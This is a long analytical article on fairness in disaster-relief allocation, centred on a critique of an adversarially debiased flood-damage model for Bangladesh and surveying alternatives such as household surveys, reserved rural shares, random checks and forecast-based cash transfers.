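Realistic delivery data also suggest that aid can sometimes be divided more fairly without delivering less of it. In *A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution*, Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr (2025) planned deliveries from a depot to shelters, using data from the 2011 earthquake in Van, Turkey, and from a district of Istanbul where people expect a major earthquake. Plans that minimised inequality alone left 50% more demand unmet on average than the most efficient plans. But a combined objective, which counted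 both unmet demand and inequality, reduced the Gini index by 34% without leaving any more demand unmet. This was possible because several plans can deliver the same total but divide it differently.

The 50% figure may overstate how much aid delivery must fall to achieve equality, because an objective that only minimises inequality does not account for the total delivered. Whether equality could be improved without reducing deliveries also depended on the time available. In one Istanbul case, the combined objective left up to 14.5% more demand unmet when the limit on total travel time was moderately tight, but none when the limit was very loose or very tight. Serving remote villages probably makes such time pressure more likely, although the study did not compare rural and urban shelters.

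### Why fair allocation and fair outcomes conflict

Jo and colleagues prove that an agency usually can't satisfy statistical parity in both aid and outcomes. Suppose that it helps the same share *p* of households in two groups, without favouring those who would gain most. The share of each group that recovers is then

recovery with aid = recovery without aid + *p* × (average effect of aid)

For recovery to be equal, aid must make up the initial difference between the groups:

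*p* × (rural effect − urban effect) = urban recovery without aid − rural recovery without aid

The agency can't control how many households would recover without aid, and it often has little control over how well aid works. Suppose that 60% of urban households and 40% of rural ones would recover without aid. If aid reaches 30% of each group and raises a recipient's chance of recovery by 30 percentage points, the recovery rates rise to 69% and 49%, and the 20-point gap remains. To close it, aid would have to raise a rural recipient's chance by about 67 points more than an urban recipient's, which is impossible because the average rural chance can rise by only 60 points, from 40% to 100%.

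Giving priority to vulnerable households helps, but usually not enough. Suppose an agency has a perfectly calibrated vulnerability score, so that households with the same score have the same chance of recovering without aid in both districts. That chance is 80% for low-risk households and 20% for high-risk ones. A third of urban households and two-thirds of rural ones are high-risk, so 60% of urban households and 40% of rural ones would recover without aid, as before. The table shows what happens when the agency helps high-risk households at the same rate in both districts.

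| High-risk households helped | Effect of aid on their chance | Urban recovery | Rural recovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Half | +30 points | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| All | +30 points | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| All | +60 points | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The gap closes only if every high-risk household gets aid and the aid removes its entire disadvantage. The score is accurate throughout, but it measures only how people would do without aid, not how much aid would help them. The effect of aid may also differ between places. A grant that rebuilds a house in town might pay for only half a house in the hills, even if both families have the same score.

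Jo and colleagues show that an agency can narrow the gap, or at least not widen it, by also considering how much each household would gain, but the households that gain most may not be the most vulnerable. Using group membership directly can reduce the gap further, and can remove it entirely if the agency has enough resources to treat everyone in the disadvantaged group and the average benefit to that group is at least as large as the initial gap. Laws often forbid using race this way, but location is less sensitive, and American disaster loan rules already treat rural areas differently.

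Even fairness measures that look alike can conflict. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) compares *improvement*, which is how much better off people are than under the least helpful service, with *regret*, which is how much worse off they are than under the best one. Suppose the best available aid could raise urban families' chance of recovery by 20 points and rural families' by 50, but an agency's programme raises them by 15 and 25. Rural families improve more, so the programme seems to favour them by the first measure. But it seems to favour urban families by the second, because they are only 5 points short of what was possible and rural families are 25 points short.

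Improvement and regret always add up to the largest possible gain, so both can be equal across groups only if that gain is the same for each group on average. In records from a regional homeless service, Mashiat and colleagues found that the actual allocation favoured households with children by one measure but not by the other. An agency that chose its measure after seeing the results could therefore defend almost the same programme against complaints from either side.

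### Should remote households get more?

The flood example does not settle the hardest question, which is whether the agency should give a rural household 1.5 grants because its repairs cost more, or use the same money to help more urban families.

The best argument against paying more to repair rural homes is that every family counts equally. Moving from equal shares to the greatest number leaves 417 more rural families without a home but rehouses 625 more urban families, a net gain of 208. Those urban families lost as much as the rural ones, and they would go without under equal shares only because rural repairs cost more. If the agency values each family's recovery equally, it is hard to justify rehousing 208 fewer families.

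The argument becomes stronger as remote aid becomes more expensive. If a rural repair took ten grants, equal shares would restore 7% of homes in each district, or 214 in total, while serving the urban district first would restore 1,050. Few people would accept restoring 80% fewer homes to equalize the percentages. At 1.5 grants per rural repair, the reduction is only 16%.

Restoring a remote home may also be a poor use of money if people can't stay there. In western Alaska, the remnants of Typhoon Halong hit the villages of Kipnuk and Kwigillingok in October 2025. *Kipnuk's rebuild nears new milestone a year after Halong* (Watson, 2026) reports that crews were repairing Kipnuk a year later, although its long-term future remained in doubt. Efforts to rebuild and to relocate Kwigillingok had both stalled, leaving evacuees far from home, according to *A Year After Floodwaters Swept Away an Alaskan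 Native Village* (Loginova, 2026). *Who pays when a remote Alaska village can no longer stay?* (Planetizen, 2026) presents the search for safer ground as part of a national debate about who should bear the costs of climate change. But a town on a flood plain may be just as unsafe, so this concern justifies checking the risk everywhere, not paying less for remote homes as such.

The best argument for paying more to help rural families starts from need. If a rural family needs 1.5 grants to recover, one grant leaves it short, while an urban family with one grant recovers fully. Higher costs also partly reflect earlier public choices, such as where governments built roads. An agency that always serves the cheapest places first will put the same villages last after every flood. Being last once might be tolerable, but a family that is last every time has no realistic prospect of help, and its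 village may become even more expensive to reach if nobody repairs the road.

Paying more to restore a rural home can even be the utilitarian choice. In the example, the greatest-total-benefit rule favours the rural district if restoring a rural home does more than 1.5 times as much good as restoring an urban one. This could happen where an urban family can rent nearby but a rural family would have to leave its land and work.

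Some evidence for this argument comes from child health. UN News' *Investing in poor children saves more lives per dollar spent* (2017) reports a UNICEF study which found that the greater results of reaching the poorest children outweighed the higher cost. Poor children are at much higher risk of dying from preventable causes, so basic care can save more of them. The study did not cover disaster aid, and remote households aren't always the poorest, so a relief agency would need to measure how much its own aid helps in each place.

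The case for paying the extra cost seems stronger when that cost is moderate, as in the example. Paying it reduces the total number of homes served by a fairly small amount, while serving the urban district first would leave five out of six rural households in need without help. When the cost is many times higher, a limit on the gap between districts is easier to defend than exact equality. The limit could be combined with cheaper help, such as temporary housing or support for families who want to move.

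The people affected may have a different view of how large a gap between the two districts is acceptable. *Equity in health and humanitarian logistics* notes that culture, social bonds and experience shape what people consider a fair distribution, and that conflict can follow if they think aid is inequitable. Before the next flood, while nobody knows whose home will need repairs, an agency could ask residents of both districts how large a gap they would accept.

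## The Bangladesh flood study: removing district information from a damage model

In December 2025, Yesmin and Akter published a model that ranks upazilas, or sub-districts, of Bangladesh for recovery aid after a flood. Yesmin's website lists the paper as accepted for a computing conference in Nanjing in May 2026. They describe the model as the first fairness-aware AI framework for post-disaster aid. They trained it to predict damage in dollars while making average predictions more alike across districts, which is a form of statistical parity. This method can help correct biased aid records, but they applied it to damage estimates, where making predictions more alike can move aid away from the places that lost most.

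### Official figures for the 2022 floods

The study uses data from the floods of May and June 2022 in north-eastern Bangladesh. The government carried out a Post-Disaster Needs Assessment (PDNA) between November 2022 and January 2023, with support from the Asian Development Bank. It found $405.5 million of damage and $489.4 million of recovery needs across nine districts, according to *Flood in NE region caused $405.5m worth of damage last year* (The Financial Express, 2023). Rural infrastructure, water resources, sanitation and agriculture accounted for 73% of the damage. The Red Cross federation IFRC put the damage to farming and livestock at $158 million.

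Other official figures differ, partly because they cover different areas. The *Community-led Housing Recovery Needs Assessment* (United Nations Development Programme, 2022) counts 18 affected districts and cites a government assessment that put the damage at $722 million. A draft Government of Bangladesh report on social protection (2024) estimates that the floods affected 4.3 million people in seven districts, compared with the PDNA's 7.2 million in nine districts.

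The floods hit some districts much harder than others. On 19 June 2022, water covered most of Sunamganj and Sylhet but only 28% of Kishoreganj and 16% of Brahmanbaria, according to the Office of the UN Resident Coordinator's *Situation Update #1* (2022). The count of affected people in Sunamganj rose from about 450,000 in that update to 1.8 million three days later, in *Situation Update #2* (2022). Yesmin and Akter give Sunamganj's damage as $159.6 million, which is 39% of the PDNA total.

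### Features and target

The dataset covers 87 upazilas in 11 districts, 48 of them in the haor wetlands. Four of the model's input features describe conditions before the flood: the poverty rate, population density, dependence on agriculture and housing quality. Seven describe the flood and its effects: water depth, duration, distance to rivers, elevation, kilometres of damaged road, damaged tube-wells and affected health facilities. The model predicts economic damage in millions of dollars.

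The road, well and clinic features are themselves measures of damage. The PDNA total includes damage to rural roads and water supplies, so part of the model's accuracy probably comes from adding up losses that surveyors had already recorded. The model is also less useful in an emergency because an agency would first have to count the broken roads, wells and clinics in every upazila. The prediction time that Yesmin and Akter emphasise, less than a hundredth of a second, does not include this count.

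### Training against an adversary

The model is a neural network with three parts. An *encoder* turns the features of each upazila into a list of numbers, called a representation. A damage predictor estimates the damage from this representation, and an *adversary* uses the same representation to predict which of the 11 districts the upazila belongs to.

In July 2026, Yesmin explained the idea in the newspaper Prothom Alo, in *When floodwaters recede, fairness should not*, using an analogy of two students. The first student works out how urgently a district needs aid, and the second sees only the first one's reasoning and has to guess the district. If the second student guesses correctly too often, the first must have used location as a shortcut. Training therefore penalises the encoder (the first student) when the adversary (the second) succeeds. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell introduced this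 method, called adversarial debiasing, in 2018.

Yesmin and Akter left the district label out of the input features, but poverty, elevation and flood depth can still reveal where an upazila is. The adversary is meant to remove that indirect information too. During training, the encoder's weights change so as to reduce

total loss = damage error − *λ* × district error

Here the damage error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual damage, and the district error is high when the adversary assigns a low probability to the correct district. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does worse. *λ* sets how much accuracy the model can lose to hide the district.

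A *gradient reversal layer* allows all three parts to be trained together. A gradient measures how fast an error would rise if one of the network's weights increased, and training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged, so the adversary learns to identify districts as usual. When the adversary's gradient travels back towards the encoder, the layer multiplies it by −*λ*, which pushes the encoder to increase the adversary's error.

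Suppose raising one encoder weight would increase the damage error at a rate of 2 and the district error at a rate of 3. With *λ* = 0, training lowers the weight because that improves the damage prediction. With *λ* = 0.5, the combined rate is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so training still lowers the weight, but more slowly. With *λ* = 1, the combined rate is 2 − 1 × 3 = −1, so training raises the weight, which makes the damage prediction slightly worse and the district harder to identify.

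Yesmin and Akter report that the adversary's loss rose during training, as they intended. The representation may no longer contain much information about the district, or this particular adversary may only have become worse at predicting the district from it. Training a new classifier to predict the district from the finished representation would help distinguish the two.

### The priority score

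The final ranking combines predicted damage with a vulnerability score:

priority = 0.6 × (predicted damage, rescaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × vulnerability

The vulnerability score is 30% poverty, 25% dependence on agriculture, 25% housing and 20% flood extent. Suppose damage predictions range from $1 million to $21 million and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An upazila with predicted damage of $11 million and a vulnerability score of 0.9 gets a priority score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. Another with predicted damage of $17 million and a vulnerability score of 0.4 gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. The first ranks higher despite its lower predicted damage because its residents are more vulnerable.

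This is sensible because dollar losses can understate need in poor places. The weights are a policy choice, though, and an agency could reasonably pick others.

### Reported results

Yesmin and Akter trained the model on 70 upazilas and tested it on the other 17. They varied *λ* and compared the model with an ordinary neural network with no adversary.

| *λ* | R² | Mean absolute error | Largest gap between district averages | Difference in error between haor and elsewhere |
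|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no debiasing) | 0.811 | $2.64 million | $6.54 million | $1.18 million |
| 0.5 | 0.796 | $2.78 million | $4.87 million | $0.84 million |
| 1 | 0.784 | $2.89 million | $3.82 million | $0.67 million |
| 2 | 0.761 | $3.14 million | $3.54 million | $0.61 million |

R² is the share of the variation in damage that the predictions account for. The gap in the fourth column is the largest difference between any two districts' average predictions. Yesmin and Akter preferred *λ* = 1, which reduces this gap by 41.6% and lowers R² by 2.7 percentage points. Doubling *λ* to 2 lowers R² by almost another 2.7 points but narrows the gap by only another $0.28 million.

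The loss of accuracy looks larger by other measures. The average error rises by 9.5%, and the average squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rises by 14%.

At *λ* = 1, 70.6% of the test upazilas changed rank significantly. Haor upazilas rose by 3.8 places on average, and upazilas with a poverty rate above 35% rose by 4.3. Because gains and losses in a ranking cancel out, if nine of the 17 test upazilas were in the haor, in line with the full dataset, the other eight must have fallen by about 4.3 places on average. These changes improved the ranking only if the upazilas that rose had greater need than those that fell, and counting changed ranks can't establish that.

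### A damage model described as an aid model

The study contains no records of who received aid after any flood. Both its model and the ordinary network that Yesmin and Akter use for comparison predict damage, so neither could have learned which districts the government used to favour, except to the extent that favouritism also affected the damage estimates.

Two later descriptions of the work do not fit the comparison network. In Prothom Alo, Yesmin writes that agencies decide by asking "who got help last time", and defends the loss of accuracy by contrasting a model that predicts past help with one that identifies present need. *FairHealth* (Yesmin, 2026), a paper on a software library that includes the flood model, refers to standard models "trained on historical allocation data". Yesmin also says in the newspaper that Sunamganj ranked 14th "under the old system", but that ranking came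 from the comparison network, not from a procedure that any agency used.

The newspaper also describes some other results inaccurately. Yesmin presents the 41.6% reduction as a narrower gap between rich and poor districts, but the study measures the largest gap between any two districts, whatever their wealth. She also says the rankings became about 40% more consistent across scenarios. The corresponding figure in the study is a 40.7% fall in how much average prediction error varied between districts, and the study includes no test of different scenarios.

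The study doesn't measure a rural disadvantage either. The adversary predicts the district, and a separate comparison divides upazilas into haor and non-haor. The library lists Sylhet, the district with the region's largest city, as haor, so an advantage for haor can also benefit urban places. If a model underestimates damage in remote villages relative to towns in the same district, removing district information does not directly correct the error. Suppose a town and a remote upazila in the same district each suffer $10 million of damage, but surveyors record only $6 million in the remote one. Both have the same district label, so the $4 million difference wouldn't help the adversary predict the district.

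Whether relief in 2022 under-served the haor is a separate question, and the relief records provide little evidence either way.

### When districts have unequal need

The stated goal of the training is to make predictions independent of district. This means the whole distribution of predictions, not just the average, must be the same in every district. The worst-hit upazila in lightly flooded Brahmanbaria would then get about the same prediction as the worst-hit one in Sunamganj.

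This would be correct only if the districts had equal need. Suppose two districts have the same number of upazilas, and true damage averages $10 million per upazila in the first and $2 million in the second. A prediction that is independent of district must have the same average in both. The common average with the smallest squared error is $6 million, which is $4 million too low for the harder-hit district and $4 million too high for the other. If an agency divided its budget in proportion to the predictions, the harder-hit district's share would fall from 83% to 50%.

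At *λ* = 1, the actual model removed only part of the gap. Shrinking the $8 million difference in this example by 41.6% would give predictions of about $8.3 million and $3.7 million. The worst-hit district would still be under-served, because it would get 69% of the money when its need would justify 83%.

The example is close to the real floods. If a dozen of the 87 upazilas are in Sunamganj, average damage by the PDNA figures was about $13 million per upazila there and $3 million elsewhere. An accurate model of the flood would therefore have a large gap between district averages. The criterion that Elzayn and colleagues used, equal chance given need, would allow that gap.

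The same method can help when the model predicts past aid. If two districts have equal need but one received less, the difference between their records is entirely due to the shortfall, so removing that difference makes the next allocation fairer. The table compares this with other cases. Each pair of numbers gives the average per upazila in districts A and B, which have the same number of upazilas. The percentages are A's share of a budget.

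| True need, A and B | Record, A and B | Share that matches need | Share based on the record | Share after full removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5 and 8 | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 and 6 | 4 and 5.4 | 63% | 43% | 50% |
| 10 and 5 | 5 and 4 | 67% | 56% | 50% |

Full removal always gives A half of the money. This completely corrects the record in the first case but does serious harm in the second, where the record was accurate. In the last two cases, A has greater need and also received a smaller share of what it needed. Removal helps in the third case because A was behind B in the record, and makes things worse in the fourth because A was still ahead. A developer can't tell which case applies without an independent measure of need.

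Payments after the 2024 floods in eastern Bangladesh would be a better candidate for this method. *Noakhali saw most damage from flooding, Feni got the most aid*, a report on findings from the think tank CPD, gives aid per person as 165.80 taka in Feni and 92.90 taka in Noakhali. A model trained on those payments would favour Feni, and removing district information would narrow the gap in aid between the two districts. But equal aid per person could still leave Noakhali with too little if its residents lost more per person.

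The health research that inspired the flood model raises the same issue. In *FairHealth*, Yesmin reports that adversarial debiasing raised a fairness ratio between the sexes from 0.23 to 0.71, where 1 means parity, in a model that detects heart attacks from electrocardiograms. Equal detection rates would be the right goal only if heart attacks were equally common among the men and women in the data. Similarly, equalising average cost predictions for Black and white patients in the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have been correct only if the two groups were equally ill.

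The vulnerability score restores some of the differences between districts, since poverty and flood extent vary from place to place. But flood extent makes up a fifth of that score, and the score makes up two-fifths of the priority, so flood extent has a weight of only 0.08 in the ranking. If adversarial training removed all district information from the damage model, the ranking would reflect the difference in severity between a devastated district and a lightly flooded one almost only through flood extent.

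### Did Sunamganj gain or lose?

The reported results seem at first to contradict this argument, because Sunamganj, the worst-hit district, appears to gain. The average error there fell 29.8%, from $3.89 million to $2.73 million, and Yesmin and Akter say the model corrected a systematic underestimate.

Correcting an underestimate in the district with the most damage means raising its predictions, which would normally widen the gap between districts. The gap could still shrink if predictions in the least damaged districts rose even more, though that combination would be unusual. Errors outside the haor increased from $2.12 million to $2.89 million, which fits this explanation. If so, the model narrowed the gap partly by predicting too much damage in places that had little. The reported errors are unsigned, so they can't confirm this.

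The average error fell by $0.61 million in the haor and rose by $0.77 million elsewhere. Yesmin and Akter call the increase an "intentional redistribution" of accuracy. But the total amount of accuracy isn't fixed, so worse predictions elsewhere do not in themselves help anyone in the haor.

### Figures that do not agree

Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Average damage is $8.14 million per upazila, or $708 million across the 87 upazilas. But Yesmin and Akter say that their data match the official total of $405.5 million exactly, which would require an average of $4.66 million. The $708 million is close to the $722 million in the other government assessment. Some values could have come from there, but the similarity may be a coincidence, and Yesmin and Akter cite only the PDNA as their source of damage estimates.

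The regional errors also differ between the text and the results table. Before debiasing, the gap in average error between the haor and elsewhere is $1.38 million in the text and $1.18 million in the table. After debiasing, the average error in the text is $2.89 million in both areas, which leaves no gap, but the table shows a gap of $0.67 million. The reported 43.2% reduction follows from the table, while the figures in the text would imply a reduction of 100%.

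Two of the fairness results after debiasing cannot both be correct as defined. Yesmin and Akter report that the largest gap between any two district averages is 3.82 and that the variance of the 11 averages is 4.23. With a largest gap of 3.82, the variance can be at most about 3.98, which occurs when about half the averages are at each end of the range. Either at least one of the reported numbers is wrong, or they come from different sets of upazilas.

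The number of districts also varies, from nine in the introduction and the PDNA to 11 in the dataset, and Yesmin and Akter do not explain the difference. They count 43,259 damaged tube-wells, which they describe as matching a subset of the PDNA, while IFRC reports 106,727 damaged water points. The gap may not be an error, because water points can include more than tube-wells.

### Seventeen test upazilas

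Even without these inconsistencies, the test would be too small to support precise claims about districts. It covers 17 upazilas in 11 districts, an average of about one and a half per district. A district's average prediction could change greatly if the test set included a different upazila.

The regional results have the same weakness. The reported errors for the haor region, $3.50 million before debiasing and $2.89 million after, equal the unweighted averages of the errors in five districts: Sunamganj, Sylhet, Habiganj, Netrokona and Moulvibazar. Each district's error is probably an average over only one to three upazilas.

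Yesmin and Akter report results from a single split into training and test data, without margins of error. Training takes less than ten minutes, so it would be easy to repeat the test with many random splits, as Aiken and colleagues did for their poverty maps. This would show whether a difference of 0.027 in R² or $0.25 million in average error is larger than chance variation.

Twelve of the 17 upazilas (70.6%) changed rank. Yesmin and Akter also say that five poor haor upazilas moved into the top 20%, but 20% of 17 is 3.4, so the top 20% could hold at most four. Five could fit if the ranking covered all 87 upazilas, but then it would include the 70 that the model had trained on.

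All 87 observations come from the same flood, so the test shows how well the model fills in missing upazilas when it was trained on most of the damage data from that flood. An agency would want to know how well it predicts damage from the next flood, and to test that a developer would have to train it on one flood and test it on another.

### One upazila or a whole district?

Yesmin and Akter's main example is an upazila in Sunamganj that rose from 14th place to 6th, with a poverty rate of 42.7% and $14.2 million of damage. The *FairHealth* paper gives the same poverty rate and ranks for "Sunamganj", but with $159.6 million of damage, the figure for the whole district. The newspaper article also describes a district that moved from 14th to 6th. A ranking of 11 districts has no 14th place, so only the original version, in which one of 17 upazilas moved up, can be right.

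The upazila's initial rank of 14th is also surprising. Its damage was well above the average of $8.14 million and its poverty rate was 10 points above average, yet it must have scored below 13 of the other 16 test upazilas. The comparison network's average error in Sunamganj was $3.89 million, and an underestimate of that size would still put the upazila's predicted damage above $10 million. The low rank could be correct if the network made an unusually large error or if the test set contained many badly damaged upazilas. Either way, one example is weak evidence that the ordinary model neglected the district.

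The library gives a different result for the district. Its sample output ranks Sunamganj first, with a priority of 0.9428, and Sylhet second, with 0.6062. That order is plausible given the damage, but the 11-district ranking is not the one in the original study.

### Where the upazila figures came from

PreventionWeb's *Post Disaster Needs Assessment (PDNA)* describes the PDNA, a public document, as an assessment of the floods' costs, impacts and recovery needs. Yesmin and Akter say that the PDNA's damage estimates and the census data on poverty and population are district-level. But their dataset has separate damage and poverty values for 87 upazilas, and they do not explain how they obtained these values.

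If a developer divides a district's total damage among its upazilas according to population and flood depth, a model that predicts upazila damage from population density and flood depth could match these figures very closely just by learning the developer's formula. An R² of 0.78 would then be weak evidence that the model predicts real damage. It would be much stronger evidence if surveyors had measured the damage in each upazila separately.

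The public code page for Yesmin's *FairHealth* describes the data only as "Government open data" covering 87 upazilas, and its aid-ranking example returns the name of a district. Yesmin has also posted a dataset called *bangladesh-flood-pdna-2022* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Outside researchers could compare its values with the PDNA's district totals and look for signs that a formula produced them, such as damage that is always proportional to population within a district. The authors could settle the question faster by explaining how they produced each value.

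### Is the loss of accuracy worth it?

Yesmin and Akter argue that systematic bias matters more than random error in individual predictions. They add that the model is more reliable when its errors are similar across districts, and that fairer aid could break cycles in which the same places remain vulnerable after every flood.

The first argument is a good one when the target is biased, because better predictions of true need can then look less accurate when tested against the records. An agency should accept that apparent loss of accuracy. The loss is much harder to defend here, because Yesmin and Akter treat the PDNA as the true measure of damage and validate their model against it. By their own standard, the debiased predictions are worse on average, and the errors that independence introduces systematically understate damage in the worst-hit districts.

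The best defence of the method is that the PDNA may undercount losses in remote areas, a limitation Yesmin and Akter acknowledge. If the undercount were much greater in some districts than in others, pulling the districts' predictions together could make them more accurate, but only where the undercounted districts had less recorded damage than the rest. Sunamganj had the highest recorded damage, so if surveyors missed losses there, the true gap between it and other districts would be even larger, and narrowing the predicted gap would add to the error.

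Yesmin and Akter recommend satellite images or reports from residents as an independent check on the PDNA. Household surveys could be another. According to IFRC, a Red Crescent assessment in December 2022 found that only 7% of the families surveyed in Sylhet and Sunamganj could rebuild their damaged houses, and only 2.3% could fully recover their livelihoods. These figures are closer to need than a damage total because they reflect what families could afford. If surveyors asked the same questions in every affected upazila, a developer could use the answers as a target, or at least test whether the debiased ranking matches them better than the ordinary one.

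The study also states some more general limitations. The model needs data from past floods and retraining as poverty and flood patterns change. It considers districts and regions but not ethnicity, gender or land tenure, any of which could affect who gets help within an upazila. Its internal representation is hard to interpret, so an official might struggle to explain to a village why it had dropped in the ranking. In Prothom Alo, Yesmin describes the work as one framework tested on one country's data from one flood year, and says it isn't a finished policy. She also urges agencies to audit their historical allocation data before they rely on it. Such audits would supply the aid records that this study lacks.

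## Other corrections, and how to audit an allocation model

When the records are accurate, removing district information from a model can take aid away from the worst-hit places. An agency can instead change what the model predicts, where the cut-off falls, what data it collects after each round of aid, or how it plans deliveries. It can also decide that a separate prediction for every household isn't worth the cost.

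### Training on surveyed need

An agency that distrusts past payments as a training target can measure need instead. After a flood, surveyors visit a random sample of households in villages and towns and record what each one still needs to recover. The developer then trains the model to predict the survey results from facts available for every place, such as flood depth and housing.

Aiken and colleagues trained their poverty maps in this way, using surveys of 20,000 to 60,000 households in seven of the ten countries. Their simulated aid programmes showed that a model with a good target can still make errors that favour one group.

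Ranking villages takes less data than ranking households. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) shows that if predicting each person's welfare is affordable, predicting area averages costs much less. Suppose surveyors visit 50 households in a village and find that 25 need help. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to rank two similar villages. But the average for 20 such villages has a margin of about 3 points, so small village samples can together reveal a large rural shortfall.

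The survey has to reach the remote villages, or it will repeat the gaps in the damage records. Residents may also overstate their losses if they think their answers determine who gets aid, so surveyors should ask about things they can check, such as a missing roof.

Surveys also take time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, 2025) examines a planner who keeps collecting data on individuals before acting. Predictions for individuals improve, but the ranking can get worse on average, and the planner may do less good, especially where inequality is high. A relief agency could avoid much of the delay by using flood depth to decide where to send the first food and shelter, and using the survey only for the larger recovery payments.

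### Reserving a share for rural areas

Another option is to leave the model alone and set aside part of the budget for rural places. Separate cut-offs worked in the satellite poverty simulations when the rural labels were reliable. *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (2025) tests a related rule for deciding where to build health posts, under which each district should get a proportional share. In the Sidama region, plans without this rule always left at least one district with a score of zero for proportional treatment. New posts added little to total coverage, which was already high, but affected equity between districts more noticeably. Where coverage is low, following such a rule could mean giving up more total coverage.

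The right rural share changes from one flood to the next. If an agency always gives rural areas 40% of its money, they will get too little when 70% of the need is in villages, and four times their share when only 10% is. A minimum share would keep the rural share from being cut too far, but it would not prevent overpayment. Setting the share from a quick survey after each flood would be better, though it brings back the problem of delay.

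A reserved share, like separate cut-offs, cannot correct the order of villages within the rural list. Accessible villages that the model ranks too high may therefore use up the whole rural budget.

### Random checks in low-ranked places

When a model ranks a village too low, the agency may never discover the mistake, because it has no reason to go there. It can find such mistakes by measuring need in a random sample of low-ranked places, and it can then add the results to the training data. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) mentions randomising and balancing immediate needs against gathering information as recent proposals for better allocation.

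Even a few checks can be informative. Suppose the model places 2,000 households below the cut-off and surveyors visit 60 of them at random. If none is in severe need, the agency can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 5%, or 100 households. If six are in severe need, the best estimate is 200 households, with a plausible range of roughly 80 to 400, and the agency would have good reason to distrust the ranking.

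The developer has to account for how the agency chose which places to survey. If surveyors visit every high-ranked village but only one in 20 low-ranked ones, each low-ranked village in the sample should count 20 times as much during training. Otherwise, the new data will mostly describe the places the model already favoured.

Travel to remote villages is expensive, and money spent on checks is not available for aid. The budget for checks should include some relief supplies so that surveyors can help any family they find without food.

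### Fairness in the delivery plan

An agency can also try to make deliveries fairer after it has decided which places to serve. *Multi-objective optimization of a truck–drone delivery system* (2026), a study from the Stevens Institute of Technology, plans truck and drone routes to reduce both the total distance travelled and the time between the earliest and latest deliveries. It also gives greater weight to more socially vulnerable communities.

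Usually no single plan is best for both goals. The researchers therefore look for the *Pareto front*, the set of plans that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. Finding the exact front takes a long time for large problems, so they use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best plans found so far. The algorithm came within 3% to 10% of the front in much less time. They tested the method on an urban flood in Hoboken, New Jersey, and a rural disaster in Hopkins County, Kentucky.

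Delaying the first delivery also reduces the gap, which is a weakness of the fairness goal. If a plan reaches its first village after one hour and its last after seven, the gap is six hours. Reaching them after six and nine hours instead cuts the gap to three, although both villages wait longer. The distance goal discourages some wasteful routes but does not rule out such delays. Minimising the longest wait would avoid the problem.

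The two cases show that the method can handle both settings, but they do not compare rural and urban residents after the same disaster. Fair routes also cannot help a village that an earlier survey or model left off the delivery list.

### Cash sent before the flood

Flood forecasts let an agency pay people without waiting for damage reports. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, Matias and Brandt (2026) report that Google's river forecasts reach up to seven days ahead and cover around 150 countries.

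GiveDirectly has planned to use these forecasts along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* explains that the charity chose villages using past floods and social and economic data, including wealth and road access. It hired the research organisation dRi to conduct a household census and baseline survey and to enrol people in advance. GiveDirectly plans to pay affected households 10,375 taka, about $85, if the forecast shows more than half of a village flooding. It also planned to check the forecasts against Bangladesh's river gauges.

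GiveDirectly planned a randomised trial for 2026 covering more than 100,000 families. One group would get cash before the flood, a second would get cash afterwards, a third would get only a warning, and a fourth would get nothing. Comparing the first group with the third would separate the effect of the money from that of the warning.

The evidence so far comes from separate programmes run by the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food agency. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) studied 300 villages in Bangladesh and 138 in Nepal. WFP paid some villages within days of the flood peak and others at least a month later, with the timing decided at random. Within each country, every household got the same amount.

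In the first survey, before the second group received its money, households paid early were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have acceptable food security. They also reported less depression and greater life satisfaction. Once both groups had received cash, they did about equally well. WFP chose both groups before the flood, so the trial does not test whether forecasts direct aid to the right places.

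*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examined WFP payments made before the 2020 Jamuna floods. Recipients were 62% less likely to recall going a full day without food during the floods than similar households that got no payment. Three months after the payment, they reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. Some of the difference could have other causes, because the study was not a randomised trial and had no data on income or wealth before the floods.

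BIGD's *Improved early action through precise targeting, timely cash and early warning* describes a trial of 8,000 households in Bangladesh that would vary the technology used to choose recipients. Such a trial could test targeting, which the WFP studies do not.

### Who can still miss out

The list of recipients may depend on relief records even though the forecast does not. In 2020, COVID-19 restrictions led WFP to use lists from earlier UN programmes and government safety nets, which would leave out any family those programmes had overlooked.

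Other families missed out on aid later in the process. WFP targeted 40,000 households, contacted 38,000 and paid 23,434, or 59% of those targeted. It had contracted only one mobile payment company, bKash, so families with an inactive account or an account at another company got nothing. WFP could probably have reached many of them by using several companies.

Mobile accounts do not seem to exclude the poor disproportionately along the Jamuna. A 2024 GiveDirectly census, cited by Pople and colleagues, found that 84% of households had one, including 87% of the poorest fifth. In rural Mozambique, by contrast, GiveDirectly estimated that enrolling people entirely by phone would probably exclude the poorest half of affected families.

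Choosing villages in advance also risks missing the ones that flood. In March 2023, as Cyclone Freddy made its second landfall in Mozambique, GiveDirectly paid 4,183 people in 11 villages after forecasts showed rivers in the region rising to dangerous levels. Severe floods missed those villages but hit some nearby ones where the charity had enrolled nobody. Enrolling more villages in person would have made the programme more flexible but left less money for aid.

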